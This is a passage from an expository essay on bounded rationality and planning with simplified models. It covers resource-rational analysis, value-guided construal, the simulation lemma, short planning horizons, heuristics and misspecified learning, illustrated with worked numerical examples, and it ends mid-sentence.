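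Russell and Subramanian also give an example with three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent knows it has 10 seconds, it should run the slowest. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds. The slowest procedure then has only a 30% chance of finishing, for an average value of 0.21, while the 5-second procedure has a 50% chance, for an average of 0.25. No sequence of the three does better than 0.25, so the agent should use a less accurate procedure even when the most accurate one is available.

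In one simulation, a machine that sorts letters by postcode had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived, and it couldn't predict when that would be. Russell and Subramanian found that running the best sequence of neural networks, from quick to slow, beat the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

A bounded-optimal agent can take actions that are clearly wrong. The workshop owner who tracks the machine's condition earns 6.3 per step, and the one who only counts steps since the last service earns 5. Suppose that tracking takes effort worth 1.5 per step and counting is free. Tracking then earns a net 4.8, so counting is the better program. The owner who counts still services a good machine a quarter of the time, and an onlooker could call each of these services a mistake. But avoiding them would require tracking the machine's condition, which adds 1.3 per step to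 earnings and takes effort worth 1.5.

Simon's satisficers could be optimal in a narrower sense than bounded optimality. As Russell and Subramanian note, researchers had worked out the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the agent's design was fixed except for that level. Bounded optimality allows any program the machine can run, including ones that plan in different models.

### Using optimal programs to explain behaviour

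Lewis and colleagues turn Russell and Subramanian's standard for designing artificial agents into computational rationality, a method for explaining what people do. The researcher specifies a machine with certain limits, the environment to which the person has adapted, and what the person is trying to achieve. The researcher then derives the best program from these, predicts how somebody running it would behave, and compares the prediction with real behaviour.

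Lewis and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which people respond aloud to a tone and press a button in response to a picture. Participants earn more for fast responses but lose points if they respond in the wrong order. People tend to be slow with the second response, and psychologists disagreed about why. Some thought the mind can select only one response at a time, while others thought participants were deliberately holding back. The researchers derived the best program for a machine that selects one response at a time and for a machine that can select both at once. Both programs produced the delay, so the delay alone isn't evidence for either theory. However, the one-at-a-time machine predicted people's response times significantly better.

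Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe a similar method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher states the problem the mind has to solve, proposes a family of algorithms it might use and the resources each would need, and finds the algorithm with the best balance between accuracy and resource use. If people don't behave as this algorithm predicts, the researcher revises the assumptions about the algorithms or the resources they need and repeats the analysis.

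### Choosing which details to plan with

These methods can apply to any kind of thinking. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to the model in which an agent plans. It proposes that people choose what to put in the model, whereas earlier theories mostly assumed that people have a complete model and save effort by searching only part of it. Ho and colleagues call the chosen model a construal and their theory value-guided construal.

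In the theory, a task is made up of details, each of which is a cause with its effect. In a living room, one detail might be that walking into the couch stops you, and another that pulling the coffee table moves it. The agent picks a subset C of these details and builds a model from them:

$$P_C(s' \mid s,a) \propto \prod_{i \in C} \phi_i(s' \mid s,a)$$

Each φ is a number that one detail assigns to a possible transition, and it is close to zero if the detail rules the transition out. For example, the couch detail rules out walking through the couch. If the agent leaves this detail out of C, it can plan a route through the couch.

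The agent then finds π_C, the best policy in this simplified model, and follows it in the real environment, where every detail applies. The score of the construal, which Ho and colleagues call its value of representation, is

$$VOR(C) = U(\pi_C) - |C|$$

where U(π_C) is the expected utility of following the policy in the real environment and |C| is the number of details in the construal. It doesn't matter how good the plan looked in the agent's own model. Somebody who plans to pull out the coffee table without thinking of the couch may expect no trouble at all, but the construal gets a poor score because they trip over the couch.

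*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a driver who wants to pass another car on the highway, where there is also a car in the passing lane and a car parked by the side of the road. To put numbers on this, suppose the trip is worth 12 if the driver never has to slow down, 10 if the driver waits for a gap before passing, and −100 if there is a crash. If the driver pulls out without waiting, there is an even chance of hitting the car in the passing lane. Each car the driver includes in their model subtracts 1 from the total.

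| Cars in the driver's model | Plan | Value the driver expects | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | wait for a gap, then pass | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Car ahead, car in passing lane | wait for a gap, then pass | 10 | 10 | **8** |
| Car ahead, parked car | pull out at once | 12 | −44 | −46 |
| Car ahead | pull out at once | 12 | −44 | −45 |
| None | drive straight on | 12 | −100 | −100 |

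The driver's plan is the same without the parked car, so leaving it out saves 1 and loses nothing. Leaving out the car in the passing lane also saves 1 but lowers the true value by 54. The best construal therefore contains the two moving cars. The driver expects the best trip under the worst construals in the table, so the theory has to score plans by their real results.

The theory also predicts some mistakes. If hitting a pothole would reduce the value of the trip by 0.5, that loss is smaller than the penalty for including the pothole in the model, so the driver with the best construal ignores the pothole and hits it.

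A detail can be worth including in the model even if it is far from the route the agent takes. Ho and colleagues use mazes in which each step, and each obstacle included in the model, carries a penalty of 1. Suppose an obstacle blocks a shortcut. An agent that leaves it out plans to take the shortcut and gets stuck, because in the basic version of the theory it keeps the same construal throughout. An agent that includes the obstacle takes another route and may never go near it. The theory therefore makes a distinctive prediction, which later experiments test, that people will notice such obstacles even when they are far from the route taken.

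In the basic version of Ho and colleagues' model, the probability of picking a construal is proportional to e^(VOR/α), with α set at 0.1, so people don't always pick the best one. This is softmax choice again, applied to construals instead of actions. With α this low, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to pick a construal as one that scores 1 point less, so the driver would almost never include the parked car. Banerjee and colleagues add a term for habits of attention, such as a tendency to ignore ice.

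### The cost of choosing a simplification

One objection is that finding the best simplification may take more work than solving the full problem. The mazes in the first experiment had seven obstacles each, so there were 128 possible construals, including the one with all seven obstacles. To calculate the theory's predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan with every construal and then test each plan in the real maze. An agent that chose a construal this way would do more work than one that just planned in the full maze, because it would make that same plan and 127 others.

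The same problem arises with the value of a computation. In the chocolate problem, the agent should do the calculation if the improvement in the expected total outweighs the effort, but it can only learn that the improvement is 23 by doing the calculation. Godara and Alemán note that deciding optimally what to compute is always at least as hard as the original problem. That decision is itself a computation, so the agent would also have to decide how much effort to put into it, and so on forever. Philosophers and economists call this the regress objection.

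Lewis and colleagues reply that the computation needed to find a program is separate from the computation needed to run it. A researcher who calculates the best program isn't claiming that the person did the same calculation. Evolution, culture or years of practice may have produced the program, and the person only has to run it. Russell and Subramanian make a similar point about artificial agents, whose designers can find the program in advance.

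Work done in advance can also save time over many later decisions. If a rule takes 1,000 hours to discover and saves a minute each time somebody uses it, 60,000 uses save as much time as the discovery took, which isn't many uses if a whole population shares the rule. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the example of chess endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces left. Building such a table is a large task, but a chess program can then look up a result without searching for it.

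An agent can sometimes avoid deciding how long to think. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent that runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Whenever the deadline arrives, the agent has finished a program designed for at least a quarter of the time that has passed. On a machine four times as fast, it would therefore do at least as well as an agent that knew the deadline in advance. If there is no deadline but each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the agent also needs to know when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, and it stops at the first answer that meets that level, as Simon's chooser does.

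Another option is to estimate the value of computations in a way that takes little computation itself, for example by considering them one at a time. But this can go wrong in the same way as update-myopia. Suppose the traveller's direct train takes 30 minutes. The other route has two connections, each with an even chance of being fast, and takes 46 minutes minus 10 for each fast connection. Checking one connection can't change her choice, because even if it is fast she would expect the route to take 31 minutes. Checking both could show that the route takes only 26, but she would never make the first check if she considered the checks one at a time.

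The reply from Lewis and colleagues works well for a program that an agent uses repeatedly, but less well for construals, because the best construal depends on the particular situation. In the maze experiments, the start, the goal and the obstacles changed on every trial, so people can't have evolved to know which obstacles to ignore. At most, evolution or experience can have given them a rule for picking obstacles that takes little computation, and such a rule will sometimes pick the wrong ones. A driver who has learned to ignore parked cars will be right nearly every time, but when one pulls out, the driver may be running the best program available and still have a bad construal. Ho and colleagues say that their calculation is not meant to describe what goes on in people's heads, and they leave open how people find good construals.

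An agent with limited resources also doesn't necessarily use them well. Evolution and practice may stop at a program that is far from the best. Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal agents only for a simple kind of machine that runs a fixed sequence of procedures, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. So the claim that people simplify optimally needs evidence from their behaviour.

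### Costs chosen after the fact

Another problem in getting that evidence is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal if they choose the penalty for thinking after they have seen the behaviour. The owner who never services the machine earns 2 per step instead of 6.3. This is optimal if thinking about the machine's condition carries a penalty of more than 4.3 per step. But we have learned only how large the penalty would have to be, and a larger one would make a much worse agent look optimal too.

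Defenders of the view can answer by keeping the penalty for computation fixed and changing the number of trials. Suppose that the calculation in the chocolate problem carries a penalty of 25. The agent should then choose chocolate without calculating when there are ten trials. With a hundred trials, however, the calculation raises the expected total from 1,000 to 1,293, so the agent should do it and try the unknown option. A reward-myopic agent, which always looks only one step ahead, would choose chocolate in both cases, so the two theories make different predictions only when there are a hundred trials.

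Ho and colleagues apply a penalty of 1 for each obstacle that a planner includes in its simplified model, and they use the same penalty in every maze. They registered their main predictions before running the experiments. They chose this penalty because it requires few assumptions about how people plan, but it treats every detail as equally hard to think about, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

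Lewis and colleagues insist that the researcher should choose the program only by how much utility it achieves, not by how well it fits the data. In one of their examples, participants looked at six strings of letters and had to say whether all of them were words. The experimenters varied how much they paid for speed and for accuracy. The best program looks at each string for longer when accuracy pays more, and so did the participants. This is fairly good evidence because the experimenters set the payments themselves. But the researchers adjusted one number, the amount of noise in the machine's perception, to fit the data.

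The method is less convincing when the researcher has more freedom. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 7 and 2, and say which they would turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The right answer is A and 2, since only these could break the rule. In one study, 4% of people gave this answer and 46% chose A and 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that A and 7 is a sensible choice for people who are used to learning about rare causes and effects. Lewis and colleagues tried two goals, checking the rule and gaining information, in an environment where the relevant properties are rare and one where they are common. A and 7 was the best choice only when the goal was to gain information and the properties were rare.

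That is a substantive explanation, and one could test it by finding out how common such properties are in everyday life. But another 33% of people chose only the A card. Lewis and colleagues suggest that differences in how much people mind spending time could explain why some of them chose a single card. The study didn't measure how much anyone minded, so this explanation would have fit a figure of 3% or 60% equally well. Lewis and colleagues accept that their framework as a whole can't be falsified and can only be more or less useful. An experiment can refute a particular combination of machine, environment and goal, but only if the researcher has committed to it beforehand.

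## The case that a simpler model can give better plans

Some researchers claim that a simpler model can give better plans even when computation is unlimited. This is a stronger claim than the arguments for economy, which all assume that computation is limited. Without that limit, the workshop owner who only counts the steps since the last service would do better, under those arguments, to track the machine's condition. The stronger claim rests on the fact that agents usually have to learn their models from experience, and a detailed model gives them more to get wrong.

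### What a simplified model has to preserve

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called a simplified decision problem a small world and the full problem, with every possibility that might matter, the grand world. Each state of the small world stands for many states of the grand world. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. The small world has three certain outcomes, but it leaves out that the convertible is worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and that he would regret buying either car if he soon ran short of money. He will choose correctly in the small world if the value he gives to owning the convertible is the correct average over these possibilities. Savage doubted that anyone could write down general rules for choosing a good small world, and he left the choice to judgment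 and experience.

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) compared five conditions under which an agent might merge states of an MDP. The strictest, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also describes, allows an agent to merge two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each merged state. The good and worn states of the workshop's machine don't meet this condition. If the machine could also be red or blue, states that differed only in colour would meet it, and an owner who ignored the colour would lose nothing.

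The loosest condition allows an agent to merge states whenever the same action is best in both, and this can lead to bad plans. Suppose soup is the best dish at each of two restaurants. It is worth 4 at the near restaurant and 10 at the far one, and the walks subtract 1 and 3. An agent that merges the restaurants expects the soup to be worth the average, 7, at both, so it chooses the shorter walk. It orders the right dish but ends up with 3 instead of 7. A slightly stricter condition, which also requires the best action to have the same value in both states, would keep the restaurants separate.

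Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the model give the right expected values. They call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Here v assigns a number to each state, and 𝒯_π v is the expected reward from one step of policy π plus the discounted average of v over the possible next states. The version with the tilde uses the model's rewards and probabilities instead.

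A model can meet this condition and still predict badly. Suppose a traveller can take a bus that always goes to stop B, from which the rest of her journey takes 20 minutes. In her model, the bus is equally likely to go to stop A, where 10 minutes remain, or stop C, where 30 minutes remain. The model never predicts the right stop, but it gives the right average of 20 minutes. If she wants to minimize her average travel time, she will make the same choice between the bus and a taxi as she would with a perfect model.

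The same model is inadequate if she has a train to catch 25 minutes after she gets off the bus. She would always catch it, but according to her model she has only an even chance, so she might pay for a taxi she doesn't need. Whether a simplification is harmless therefore depends on what the agent wants. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent, and that only the true model is value equivalent for all policies and functions.

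They also tested the idea on two small grid problems and a pole-balancing task. They collected data by acting at random, then used it to train one model to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible and another to be value equivalent. Then they planned in each model and tried the plans in the real environment. The value-equivalent models gave better plans, especially when the researchers limited the models' complexity. A limited model can't get everything right, and the usual fitting method may use the model's capacity on details that don't affect the plan.

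Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning in a model it has learned. But in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2024), Jinke He and colleagues found that this model is accurate for the kinds of play it was trained on and much less accurate for unfamiliar policies, which a planner has to evaluate in order to improve on its current policy.

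### How small errors add up

Most learned models are only approximately right. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's value when an agent calculates it with such a model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, but in each state it assigns a share ε of the probability, called the total variation error, to the wrong next states. For example, ε is 0.01 if the model gives a machine a 51% chance of wearing out when the true chance is 50%.

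Let V(s) be the true value of a policy in state s and V̂(s) its value in the model, and let P and P̂ be the true and modelled probabilities of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\big]V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]$$

The first sum is the effect of one wrong prediction. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a share ε of the probability changes their average by at most ε/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of the errors in the next states, so it can't exceed Δ, the largest error in any state. Therefore

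$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It appears twice because a longer future gives the model more chances to be wrong and lets each error affect more reward. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the agent can misjudge a policy's value by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

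The loss from choosing the wrong policy can be up to twice this error, because the agent may undervalue the best policy and also overvalue the one it picks (Lobel and Parr, 2024, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*).

However, the lemma often exaggerates the danger. Its proof adds a new error of ε at every step, even for imagined futures that have already gone wrong. After 100 steps with an ε of 0.01, this amounts to treating the whole prediction as wrong. Lobel and Parr point out that at least a share (1 − ε)^t of the probability is still in the right place after t steps, which is 37% after 100. From this they derive a limit that no proof could improve on without further assumptions:

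$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ε at 0.01, the new limit on the error is 0.83 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and about 50 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.999, no policy is worth more than 1,000, but the original lemma allows an error of 9,990. The new limit is 909.

An error that large is possible when the agent can't recover from an imagined event. Suppose a machine earns 1 on every step forever, but the agent's model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. With γ at 0.99, the machine is worth 100, but the agent values it at about 50. The imaginary breakdowns lower the agent's estimate in the same way as heavier discounting.

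In many problems, the agent can recover. The workshop owner who services the machine whenever it is worn earns 6.33 per step on average. If the owner's model has a good machine wearing out 51% of the time instead of 50%, the estimate falls only to 6.28, because servicing also fixes the machine in the model. Errors can also cancel out. In the bus example, ε is 1, its largest possible value, yet the traveller's estimate of her average travel time is exactly right.

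### More detail means more to estimate

The lemma takes the size of the error as given. In practice, the error depends on how much data the agent has and how many quantities it has to estimate from that data.

Suppose the workshop processes ten materials, and the machine's chance of wearing out on a single run is 50% on average but typically differs by 10 percentage points from one material to another. The owner has seen four runs with each material. If the owner estimates a separate chance for each material, the estimates are typically off by about 25 points. If the owner instead uses all forty runs to make a single estimate for every material, it is typically off by about 13 points. The simpler model wrongly treats the materials as the same, but its estimate is still closer to the truth. The detailed model becomes more accurate after about 22 runs per material, and after 100 its typical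 error is 5 points, against 10 for the simple model.

A shorter planning horizon can help for a similar reason. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate an MDP's transition probabilities from data and then plan as if the estimates were exact. The agent may plan with a discount factor lower than the environment's true one, which shortens its horizon. Like a reward-myopic agent, it loses some reward in the long run, but it also has fewer chances to choose a bad plan because of errors in its estimates.

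Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means choosing from so many candidates that the winner fits chance patterns in the data. Here the candidates are the policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. If the planner ignores the future, there is only one candidate (assuming no ties), the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state. The number of candidates grows as the discount factor rises, and with two actions and ten states it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a bad one looks best by luck.

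They prove a limit on the resulting loss. Let H be the true horizon 1/(1−γ) and h the horizon that the agent plans with, calculated in the same way from its own discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has seen each action n times in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss}\le (H-h)+2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_h|}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_h| is the number of policies that could be best at horizon h. The first term is what the agent may lose by ignoring later rewards. The second is what it may lose because of errors in its model. This second term grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the data accumulate. If we ignore the slow change in the logarithm, the horizon that minimizes the total is proportional to the square root of n, so that horizon doubles with four times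 as much data.

This formula's bounds are too loose to be much use as guarantees. With ten states, two actions, a true horizon of 100 and 95% confidence, the best horizon under the formula reaches even ten steps only after about 11,000 observations of every action in every state. The loss is then guaranteed only to be below 95 out of 100. The formula shows that a trade-off exists, but experiments are needed to find out whether it matters with realistic amounts of data.

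Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each MDP, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, planned in it with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and tested the plans in the real MDP. The best discount factor was on average between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the data sets grew. Those values correspond to looking two or three steps ahead, when the true horizon was 100. The problems were small enough to solve exactly, so the advantage of the short horizon did not come from saving computation.

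They found the same pattern with a planner called UCT, which uses an accurate simulator but samples only some possible futures. The best planning depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. More computation would have reduced the errors here, so this experiment also supports the argument from economy.

An agent can benefit from a short horizon only if it knows how short to make it. Jiang and colleagues had the agent choose its discount factor by cross-validation, a standard method in which it divides its data into three parts, plans with two and evaluates the plan with the third. No single discount factor worked well for every amount of data, but an agent using this method came close to the best one each time.

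How far these results carry over to other problems depends on how long the effects of an action last. In the random MDPs, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the agent's first action matters little after a few steps, and the agent loses little by looking only a short way ahead. The first action can matter for much longer in the chocolate problem, where trying the unknown option once can benefit the agent on every later trial. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from looking only a short way ahead when the model is accurate. Without such features, the agent may need to look far ahead even if it has little data.

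### Heuristics that ignore information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made a similar argument about everyday judgments. In one of the rules he studied, take-the-best, a person compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves on to the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. For example, somebody guessing which of two cities is larger might check whether only one has a team in the top football league, and if so choose that city and ignore everything else.

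In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on twenty sets of real data. On the data the methods were fitted to, regression got 77% of comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On new data, regression got 68% right and take-the-best got 71%. Gigerenzer explains such results by dividing a method's errors into bias, which comes from its built-in assumptions, and variance, which comes from its sensitivity to the particular data it was fitted to. A simple rule has more bias but less variance, so it can do better when data are scarce. He calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the structure of the environment where it is used, so no rule is rational everywhere.

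But the comparison with regression doesn't show that ignoring information is the best policy. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart and colleagues proved that take-the-best is equivalent to a statistical method that uses all the clues but starts with infinitely strong assumptions about their weights. Ordinary regression makes no such assumptions. In all of their simulations, methods between these two extremes did better than either, so giving weak evidence less weight worked better than ignoring it.

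The same reasoning applies to planning horizons. The agents that Jiang and colleagues studied plan as if one estimated model were certain. An agent with unlimited computation could instead consider every model consistent with its data, weight each by its probability, and choose the policy with the best average result. If its initial probabilities are sensible, it has no reason to shorten its horizon. So even with unlimited computation, a simpler model can give better plans than a single detailed model treated as certain, but it has no advantage over an ideal planner that accounts for its own uncertainty. In practice, such ideal planning is far from feasible, because the agent faces a POMDP in which the environment's rules are part of the hidden state.

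### Planners look for the errors in their models

A low average error may not protect an agent, because planning selects the action that looks best, and an action can look best because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a driver can choose between ten routes that all take 30 minutes, and her estimate for each is typically off by 5 minutes in either direction. Her lowest estimate will average about 22 minutes. With a hundred routes it will average about 17, so her error about the route she picks tends to grow with the number of routes she considers.

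This is the main objection to planning in a simplified model, because the model's omissions often make the world look easier than it is. As in the maze example, an agent can get stuck because its map lacks a single obstacle that blocks a shortcut. More computation makes this more likely, since a planner that searched less might not have found the shortcut.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second simulation lemma, which uses the model's average error over the agent's data instead of its largest error anywhere. The average is much easier to measure, but the formula then needs an extra term for how far the new policy differs from the one that produced the data, because that data may not cover the new policy's choices, such as a shortcut the agent has never taken.

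A model with better predictions may even give worse plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for planning towards distant goals. This may be because the planner relied on the sharper predictions and chose more extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

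#### Short simulated runs

An agent can limit the damage by simulating only a few steps at a time, starting from a state it has actually reached. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a five-step simulation has no errors 95% of the time, and a 100-step simulation has none 37% of the time. Michael Janner and colleagues based a well-known learning method on short simulations like these in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) described agents that learn how reliable their model is around each state and look further ahead where it is more reliable.

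An agent that simulates only a few steps ahead can still take distant rewards into account. It can learn from experience roughly how much reward to expect from each state onward, and add the estimate for the last simulated state to the rewards from the simulation. It doesn't have to predict how it will reach the distant rewards.

Short planning horizons still help recent systems, which have better models than systems had in 2015. *HaM-World* (2026) tests an agent on four simulated control tasks, where it replans after every step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the reward on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the agent's usual horizon of 6, even though planning took three to five times as long.

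But shortening a simulation doesn't remove an error in its first step, as when a driver pulls out in front of a car that isn't in her model.

#### Measuring only the errors that affect decisions

Another reply to the objection is that total prediction error is the wrong measure. Recent writing on world models (learned models of an environment) increasingly takes this view. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control, and that a model that tracks what matters for a decision may produce poor pictures.

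Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this idea by changing where a model's errors fall while keeping their total size the same. Their environment is an 8-by-8 grid with a wall down the middle. The agent has to pick up a key, open the only door in the wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. The six that matter give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe coloured lights and moving objects that don't affect the task.

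The researchers built 48 models by taking the true rules of the environment and adding random noise to the predictions, with separate amounts for the six numbers that matter and the six that don't. The same planner used every model. It simulated all 256 sequences of four actions, rated the states at the end with an exact table of values, took the first action of the best sequence and then planned again. Besides the total error over ten simulated steps, Wang and colleagues calculated what they call decision-relevant prediction error, which counts only the numbers that matter. Here are some of their results:

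| Noise on what matters | Noise on the rest | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The models in the second and last rows have almost the same total error, but one succeeds 97% of the time and the other 37%. The model in the third row has about ninety times the total error of the perfect model and produces equally good plans. A little noise in the numbers that matter is also harmless, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell and the noise rarely changes which cell that is.

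Across all 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for decision-relevant error. This measure is −1 if success always falls as error rises and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

Much of this follows from the design. The planner never uses the six irrelevant numbers, so noise in them can't affect its choices, and Wang and colleagues accept that this part is true by definition. The experiment adds evidence of how badly the usual measure can rank models, even in a simple environment.

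Which parts of a model need to be accurate also depends on the task. In a second version, one of the lights indicates which of two cells is the goal, and entering the other cell ends the run with a penalty. Success fell from 97% to 82% when the model had noise on that light, but stayed at 97% when it had similar noise on a different light, even though the model's total error was slightly higher in the second case.

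Decision-relevant error was much less useful for models that had learned from data. Wang and colleagues trained seven of these, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The one that learned to predict only the six numbers that matter had the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, but succeeded just 4% of the time. As it simulated further steps from its own predictions, it drifted into states unlike any in its training data. Leaving out irrelevant details in this way made the plans much worse, so knowing which details are irrelevant isn't enough.

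Another model learned from 12,000 random actions, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that reaching the key means carrying it. The door therefore stayed shut in its simulations, and the agent wandered on the wrong side of the wall without reaching the goal. Mispredicting an event that happens once per run barely raises the average error over many steps, even if the whole plan depends on that event.

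An agent also has to find out what matters, which Wang and colleagues knew because they had built the environment. When they tried to estimate what matters from data, about 40% of the weight went to numbers that have no effect on the task, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Leaving some relevant numbers out of the measure did no harm in their tests, but adding one irrelevant light to the correct six weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45.

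## The case that simplification builds in errors that experience may not correct

More experience should reduce the errors an agent makes from lack of data, but it may never reduce the errors that come from simplifying its model. If the model leaves out some fact, the agent will attribute that fact's effects to something else, and more experience may only make it more confident in the wrong explanation. Economists call this misspecified learning, where "misspecified" means that the agent's set of candidate models doesn't include the true environment.

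### Learning when every candidate model is wrong

Suppose a gambler watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but she considers only two possibilities, a 50% chance of heads and an 80% chance. Bayes' rule only compares these two, so she can't learn from it that both are wrong. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the results favour 50% over 80% by about 4,700 to one, and she will soon be almost certain that the coin is fair.

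In general, a Bayesian agent's beliefs settle on the candidate that is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under candidate θ, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under the truth and its probability under the candidate, and it is zero only if the two agree. It is 0.020 for the gambler's 50% candidate and 0.105 for her 80% candidate. The logarithm of her odds in favor of the 50% candidate therefore grows by the difference, 0.085, on an average toss. Because this growth accumulates, she eventually becomes almost certain of the closer candidate, even when it is only slightly closer.

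If two candidate models are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs may never settle. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) gives the example of a fair coin and an agent that thinks the chance of heads is either 25% or 75%. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and every tail divides them by three. An agent that starts with even odds will be 99.6% sure of 75% after seeing five more heads than tails, and a later run of tails will make it just as sure of 25%.

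### A stable mistake

The gambler's beliefs have no effect on the coin. But when an agent acts on its beliefs, they affect what it observes next. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a seller who doesn't realize that a sale on one day makes a sale on the next day more likely. To put numbers on their example, suppose she can sell at most one item a day, at a price of 2 or 3, with these chances of a sale:

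| | Price 2 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| After a day with a sale | 90% | 80% |
| After a day without a sale | 40% | 20% |

The best policy is to charge 3 after a sale and 2 otherwise, which earns about 1.87 a day. The seller can't find this policy, because her model leaves out the previous day and assigns a single probability of a sale to each price.

Suppose she usually charges 3 and tries 2 on a few days chosen at random. At 3, she sells on half of all days and earns an average of 1.5 a day. Half of her trials of 2 therefore follow a sale, so she sells on 65% of those trial days and earns an average of 1.3. She concludes that 3 is the better price. But if she charged 2 every day, more of her days would follow a sale, and she would sell on 80% of all days and earn an average of 1.6.

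Starting with the lower price doesn't help. Most of her occasional trials of 3 would then follow a sale, so they would succeed 68% of the time and earn 2.04 on average, compared with 1.6 for the lower price, and she would raise her price. Whatever random mixture of the two prices she charges, her days at 3 earn more on average than her days at 2. Her experience therefore always leads her to the higher price, even though charging it every day earns less than charging the lower price every day.

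### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In the paper that introduced the idea, Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, named this kind of steady state after the statistician Robert Berk, who had studied beliefs when every candidate is wrong, and the mathematician John Nash. Their version for MDPs has three conditions. The agent's policy must be optimal in its model, given its belief. The long-run frequency m(s, a) of each state and action must be the one that this policy produces in the real environment. And the belief must give weight only to candidates that minimize

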